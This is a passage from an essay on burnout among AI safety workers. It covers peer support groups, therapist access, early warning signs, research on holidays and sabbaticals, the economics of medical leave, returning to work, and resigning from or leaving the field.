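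The groups may still be worth funding. In its 2024 appeal, the organisation asked for $30,000 to offer about 75 places at low or no cost to participants, which is about $400 per place. A participant spends about 40 hours on the programme over eight weeks. If she really gained eight hours a week, she would recover that time in five weeks. If she gained one hour a week, it would take 40 weeks, which many people would accept if they also felt less anxious.

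A funder could get a much better estimate by paying for a trial in which half the applicants, chosen at random, start at once and the other half start three months later. Comparing the two halves just before the second half starts would show how much people improve without the programme. Researchers have already registered a trial that compares versions of the programme, which could show whether a cheaper version works as well, but not whether either is better than waiting.

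### Therapists, coaches and spare capacity

People who want individual help can search directories. The Mental Health Navigator, which serves effective altruists, lists 80 providers, and the blog Astral Codex Ten has a list of recommended therapists and psychiatrists. One writer who works on AI safety didn't find these especially useful when looking for a therapist. The writer proposed an actively maintained network of vetted clinicians who have worked with people in the field.

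A coach replied that there was already plenty of capacity. In nearly five years, the coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences and taken on fewer than half of them. A channel for coaches and therapists had 122 members. The low number of enquiries is puzzling in a community where most survey respondents reported burnout or trouble switching off.

Part of the answer may be that coaches and clinicians do different jobs, so there could easily be too many coaches and too few therapists. Anyone can call themselves a coach, while a therapist who treats depression usually needs a licence, and often a separate one for each state or country. Another commenter, who works in mental health, thought it nearly impossible for now to supply AI safety with specialists, because of shortages and burnout among clinicians. The coach also described their approach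 to business as low-pressure, so other coaches may be busier.

Price can't be the only reason people don't get help, because Rethink Wellbeing has free places and says its main difficulty is reaching people. Some may not know that help exists. Others may distrust a long list of providers they don't know, or feel that therapy takes time away from their work. These problems need different responses, so before paying for a new network, a funder should ask people who considered getting help why they didn't.

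If distrust turns out to be the reason, vetting therapists would be worth the money. Someone would have to check each therapist's licence, fees and vacancies every few months, since a list full of people who aren't taking clients is discouraging. The therapists would need to be able to hear a client's fear of human extinction without treating it as a delusion or agreeing with every conclusion the client draws from it, but they wouldn't need to follow AI research.

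### Who should provide the care

Employers can make counselling easier to get by offering it, but they also have an interest in how their employees behave. Fleming describes critics who see workplace wellbeing schemes as a way to make staff more productive and compliant, or as an excuse for employers to leave bad conditions alone. A researcher who thinks their company is acting recklessly should be able to discuss this with someone the company can't fire.

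Close communities have a similar problem even when no employer is involved. One participant in an online discussion warned that getting emotional support, career advice and research colleagues from the same small group is a recipe for a cult. In AI safety, the leader of a support group might later review a member's grant application. A member who knows this may mention mild stress but not panic attacks.

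Peer groups can help a lot, because people feel less alone among others who understand the work. Members could come from different organisations, and nobody should share a group with their manager, their funder or anyone likely to judge their next application. Groups don't have to discuss feelings to help. A commenter from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings where people from different companies worked through similar technical problems. The meetings weren't meant as support, but they made the commenter feel less alone with a difficult problem.

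Employers can pay for individual care through an outside service that reports only how many people used it. In a very small organisation, perhaps the service should not report even that number. An even simpler option is a fixed allowance that staff can spend on a therapist of their choice.

Someone who has seen confidential test results may avoid therapy because they don't know whether they can mention the results to a therapist. They can usually describe fear, guilt or a conflict with a manager without revealing how a model works. But employers should tell people in writing, when they join, what they can discuss with a therapist, so that they don't have to work it out during a crisis.

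## Noticing burnout early, taking leave and deciding whether to return

Good managers and long grants won't prevent every case of burnout. Usually the person affected or a close colleague has to notice that something is wrong, ideally while a lighter week might still be enough for recovery.

### Early signs

| Sign | How it might look in a grantmaker | Support from studies that follow people over time |
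|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | She lies awake or wakes at four | Some, but the results are mixed |
| Waking up stressed | She dreads her inbox before getting up | None found for predicting burnout |
| Falling motivation | She puts off proposals she would once have enjoyed | Little, except where it overlaps with cynicism |
| Cynicism | She assumes applicants are wasting her time | Predicts later cynicism |
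| Slower decisions | She rereads a simple case three times | None found for predicting burnout |

Of the possible early signs, poor sleep has the most research behind it, though it is unclear whether it comes before burnout or after. *A narrative review of the physiology and health effects of burnout*, which is about veterinarians, says that new or worsening insomnia may precede and predict burnout. *Physical, psychological and occupational consequences of job burnout* describes studies of 1,356 and 3,235 employees in which burnout predicted new or worse insomnia, but a Swedish study of 1,258 workers found no link between burnout and new cases. In either case, a month of bad sleep is a good reason to cut back on work.

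Cynicism tends to last. In a four-year study, *Relationship Between Effort-Reward Imbalance, Over-Commitment and Occupational Burnout in the General Population*, the best predictor of people's later exhaustion or cynicism was their earlier score on the same scale. Some people may be more cynical than others, so a change from someone's usual attitude, which a colleague may notice first, is more informative than the attitude itself.

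Everyone has some of these signs after a bad week. A reasonable rule of thumb is to act if two or more of them last a month, or continue for two weeks after the deadline that seemed to explain them. Slow decisions alone may only mean the cases have become harder.

### When to see a doctor

Suicidal thoughts need immediate help, whatever their cause. Anyone who might act on them should call emergency services or go to an emergency department, and someone should stay with them. People in the United States can call or text 988, and people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123. A worried colleague can ask directly whether someone is thinking about suicide, because asking doesn't put the idea in their head.

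It is also time to see a doctor if someone has had low mood or loss of interest for two weeks, has slept badly most nights for a month, has panic attacks, relies on alcohol to get through the evening or struggles with ordinary tasks such as cooking. The doctor can check for depression and for physical causes that a holiday won't cure, such as thyroid disease, anaemia or sleep apnoea.

Some people put off getting help because they expect to have to explain AI first. A coach who works with people in the field writes in *Knowing too much alone* that the explanation can take up most of a therapy session. The coach acknowledges having a professional interest in the subject, but the complaint is plausible. A doctor can assess sleep, mood and safety without this background, so it is enough to say, "My job involves serious risks and I can't stop thinking about it."

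### Lighter weeks, holidays and new tasks

A lighter week is the easiest change to try. A grantmaker who normally decides on eight proposals a week could decide on four and hand the rest to a colleague. If she sleeps better by the second weekend, her workload was probably part of the problem. If two light weeks don't help, she needs a bigger change.

Holidays help, but researchers disagree about how long the benefit lasts. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* (2023) pooled 13 studies of 1,428 people, whose holidays averaged 11 days. Wellbeing rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but after the first week back it was no longer clearly above its earlier level. *I Need a Vacation* (Grant, Buchanan and Shockley, 2025) pooled 32 studies and found a larger benefit that faded more slowly. *Holiday benefits last longer than we thought* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that wellbeing was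 still higher 21 days after people returned, and that the researchers estimated the effect could last up to 43 days.

Part of the uncertainty comes from when researchers take the first measurement. People are often stressed just before a trip, when they are packing and finishing work, so comparing with that week overstates the holiday's benefit. Even by the longer estimate, the benefit lasts only about six weeks, so one summer holiday can't make up for a year of overwork.

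This favours spreading holidays out. Suppose someone has five weeks of leave a year and the benefit of any break lasts three weeks after it ends. Taking each week separately would give them 20 weeks of holiday or its after-effects, while taking all five together would give them eight. This leaves out that longer holidays gave people a bigger boost, though it also faded faster. In a trial of 40 managers, *Short Vacation Improves Stress-Level and Well-Being in German-Speaking Middle-Managers*, four nights off still seemed to help 30 to 45 days later. But the trial compared a hotel stay with a holiday at home, so it had no group that kept working.

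Coming back to a large backlog may be one reason the benefit fades. The researchers who did the larger analysis suggest keeping a day or two free before starting work again, according to the University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting*. Keeping up whatever was restful also helps. In *Effectiveness of the mobile application Holidaily in reducing work-related rumination*, Thomsen, Syrek and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 190 workers who often brooded about work either to use an app that encouraged restful activities before and after a holiday, or to wait for it. Two weeks after the holiday, brooding was 22% below its earlier level in the app group and 7% below it in the waiting group. The trial had no comparison group after that, so we don't know how long the difference lasted.

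If symptoms of burnout return within days of every holiday, a change of task or manager makes more sense than another holiday. A model tester could stop testing new releases for three months. Changing managers is harder in a team of six, but a senior colleague could take over supervising the person. The team loses some experience either way, though less than it would if the person left.

### Medical leave and severe burnout

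Medical leave is for people who are too ill to work, or whose work is making them worse. The rules on pay and job protection vary by country and contract, so it is worth checking them before resigning. Someone on a short fellowship may have very little protection.

The best evidence on recovery from severe burnout comes from Sweden, where doctors can diagnose "exhaustion disorder", which is severe, lasting exhaustion caused by stress. *Course of mental symptoms in patients with stress-related exhaustion* followed patients at a specialist clinic. Their burnout symptoms fell most in the first three months of treatment, but a third still had severe symptoms after 18 months. By then only about one in ten scored above the cut-off for probable depression or anxiety, so those problems had mostly improved faster than the exhaustion.

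Glise, Wiegner and Jonsdottir (2020), in *Long-term follow-up of residual symptoms in patients treated for stress-related exhaustion*, surveyed 217 former patients seven years after they sought care, and almost half still reported fatigue. *Exhaustion disorder*, a review of this research, reports that 73% of these patients tolerated stress less well than before, and that a third of the 163 who were clinically assessed were still clinically exhausted. Yet 87% were no longer on sick leave, so many had gone back to work without feeling fully recovered.

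These patients were ill enough to need specialist care, and many people without the diagnosis are also tired, so we can infer little from the figures about a researcher who has had a bad month. But they are a good reason to get help early and, for someone severely burned out, not to promise a return to full capacity after six weeks.

Some former patients also thought they had changed for the better. Ellbin, Jonsdottir and Bååthe (2021), in *Who I Am Now, Is More Me*, interviewed 20 people 7 to 12 years after they fell ill. One theme was becoming "a more authentic me", and another was that "the struggle never ends".

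### Sabbaticals

A sabbatical is a long, planned break from usual duties. *Sabbatical Leave* (Davidson, Eden and colleagues, 2010) compared 129 academics on sabbatical with 129 colleagues who kept working, matched by department, rank, seniority and sex. Both groups answered questions before, during and after the leave. The table shows their average burnout, measured with exhaustion questions from the Maslach Burnout Inventory.

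| Group | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sabbatical | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Kept working | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| On sabbatical and more detached from work | 2.60 | 1.22 | 2.14 |
| On sabbatical and less detached from work | 2.34 | 1.47 | 2.13 |

Burnout fell by almost half during the sabbatical, but by the middle of the first semester back it was no longer clearly below its starting level. Stress from academic work stayed slightly lower.

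Burnout rose again in everyone who went back to work. It was still significantly lower than before the sabbatical only among people who had detached more. But they had started out more burned out, and they ended up at practically the same level as those who had detached less. Some of their extra improvement may have happened because unusually high scores tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

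The academics were 56 on average, nearly all had tenure, and only a small share of those invited completed all the questionnaires. A 28-year-old on a six-month grant might find it harder to rest. Still, most of the benefit disappeared after the academics returned to much the same job, which suggests that a sabbatical works best when something about the job changes too. Ajeya Cotra returned from her sabbatical to a different role and manager.

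Some people use a sabbatical to leave their jobs. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Transformative Potential of Sabbaticals* describes interviews with 50 professionals. In one group of 23, many had left unexpectedly because of a toxic workplace. They wanted only to rest at first but later tried new kinds of work, and their lives tended to change the most. Another 13, who alternated between rest and projects, mostly went back to their old positions. Most of the sabbaticals were unpaid, and all the interviewees were successful, many with savings. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have left anyway.

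### What four months' leave costs an employer

Suppose a researcher takes four months off after eight years, or about 4% of her working time. If she left for good, the organisation would lose a year of her output while it found and trained a replacement.

Four months is a third of a year, so on output alone the leave makes up for the lost work if it lowers her chance of leaving by 33 percentage points, for example from 50% to 17%. Cutting a 50% risk by a third, to 33%, would save only two months of expected output.

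| Output lost if she leaves | Fall in her chance of leaving that pays for the leave |
|---|---|
| Six months | 67 points |
| One year | 33 points |
| Two years | 17 points |

If someone has a 20% chance of quitting, leave can't lower that chance by 33 percentage points. If losing her would mean losing a year of work, the calculation therefore supports leave only for people who are already quite likely to quit. It is a poor argument for giving everyone a sabbatical, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

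The calculation also assumes that she would work at full strength if she stayed. If exhaustion has cut her output to 70%, she loses only 2.8 months of normal work by taking four months off, and the break-even falls to 23 points. She may also work better when she returns, and colleagues who see her take leave may be more willing to ask for help before they burn out.

Other omissions make leave look better than it is. The employer may have to pay for cover as well as her salary, and her colleagues may become overloaded. If AI timelines are short, four months of work now could be worth more than four months later. If the output she would lose by quitting were worth half as much, the break-even would rise to 67 points. Leave could also make her more likely to quit, by giving her time to find something she prefers.

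If she moves to another AI safety organisation, her employer loses her, but the field may lose only a few weeks of her work. Her health also matters in its own right, so an employer shouldn't refuse leave to someone who is ill just because the estimated net benefit is slightly negative.

### Going back

Before an employee returns from burnout leave, she and her manager should agree on what caused the burnout and what will be different. Swedish researchers tested a structured way to do this with people on long-term sick leave. An interviewer asked the employee what had led to the burnout and what needed to change, asked the supervisor similar questions, and then brought the two together to look for solutions.

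The first results were encouraging. Karlson, Jönsson and colleagues (2010), in *Return to work after a workplace-oriented intervention for patients on sick-leave*, compared 74 people who went through this process with 74 who had declined to take part. After 18 months, 89% of the first group were back at work at least part-time, against 73% of the second. But the second group may have declined because they were more ill or got on badly with their supervisors.

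*Long-term stability of return to work after a workplace-oriented intervention* (Karlson, Jönsson and Österberg, 2014) followed 68 of the pairs for another year. *Combined Interventions to Reduce Burnout Complaints and Promote Return to Work* calls the effect stable, but gives figures of 82.4% and 77.9%, or 56 people against 53. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance, and *Exhaustion disorder* describes later trials of workplace dialogue that found no benefit. The conversation is still a sensible way to find out what needs to change, but it may not lead to an earlier return to work.

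Suppose a tester burned out because only she could run the tests before each model release. Her employer should train a second person before she comes back. She could then, for example, work three mornings a week for two weeks, five mornings a week for the next four weeks, and four full days a week for another six. A colleague should keep handling her old queue until the twelve weeks are over, so she doesn't spend her first mornings catching up on four months of messages. After medical leave, a doctor should help set the pace, and she should add hours only if she is still sleeping well.

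Before she starts, she and her manager should also set a review date, perhaps in week 12. They can then check her sleep, her actual hours and whether the second tester is sharing the work. If the employer never trained anyone, she should ask for a different role or plan to leave, because another attempt under the same conditions will probably end the same way.

*Temporal Stages of Burnout* describes a seven-step guide to returning to work that depends on managers and direct supervisors agreeing to it first. A small nonprofit could do without the guide's committees, but its director would still have to accept that some work will take longer.

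### Resigning on principle

Some people leave because they think the work is wrong. Jacob Coxon, who helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry altogether. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

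He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. That suggests he meant what he said, though he still had shares in OpenAI, and an exhausted person might also give up money to leave.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that two of the researcher's colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning while still working at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. People who agree about the danger can therefore make different decisions about whether to stay.

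Mrinank Sharma's reasons are less clear. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his 2026 resignation letter, he wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. This suggests he left on principle, but CNN noted that he didn't say why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig was more specific when she left OpenAI the same week, citing deep reservations about its advertising strategy.

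None of these accounts gives burnout as the reason for leaving, so there isn't enough evidence to count these departures as burnout. Doing so would also let a company treat criticism as a symptom of burnout.

People who are unsure about their reasons could imagine a rested, capable friend being offered their job. If they would urge the friend to refuse it on moral grounds, their objection is probably about more than tiredness. If they would recommend the job but can't face it themselves, they may need rest or better conditions.

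Someone can be burned out and also have a moral objection to their work, because working against one's values is exhausting. If they can wait, they should usually rest before making a permanent decision. But if an employer asks them to do something seriously wrong, they should refuse immediately, however tired they are.

### What leaving costs

Leaving the field is the largest step, especially for people whose friends, income and identity all depend on it. Some could also lose a visa or health insurance. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* notes that people who join in mid-career may already have given up status, a professional network and a city they liked, so going back can be harder than it sounds.

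One person in Washington, D.C. left a job working with children after a reading group, a fellowship and conversations with prominent effective altruists convinced them that the movement needed them. They were unhappy and unproductive for years. When they tried to go back to their old job, they could no longer do it as well, and the family support they had counted on was no longer available. They said they would pay about a third of their net worth to undo their involvement.

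They had joined effective altruism in general rather than AI safety, and one account can't show how common this is. They thought organisers should first ask newcomers to try a project without giving up anything else, and see how it goes. Following that advice would also make AI safety easier to leave.

Leaving may not stop the worry. A commenter on *Enjoy the process* had stayed away from AI safety for a few years and still couldn't stop thinking about it. They later planned to help build infrastructure for projects, this time trying to enjoy the work.

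People far from the main AI safety centres face their own difficulties. In a comment on Julian Hazell's post *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026), the person who had returned to a normal job in Philadelphia said that trying to help with AI safety had made them feel the world's bad priorities far more viscerally than work on poverty or animal welfare had. They suggested that people there without an AI safety job set a reminder to call their members of Congress every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise not think about AI safety too much. They also suggested starting a local group.

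Someone who isn't in danger or being asked to do something wrong can leave gradually. Before resigning, they could save several months' living costs, get back in touch with a former employer and see old friends. They could also try a part-time role, or a related job in ordinary cybersecurity, and decide after six months whether they miss the field or mainly the people in it.
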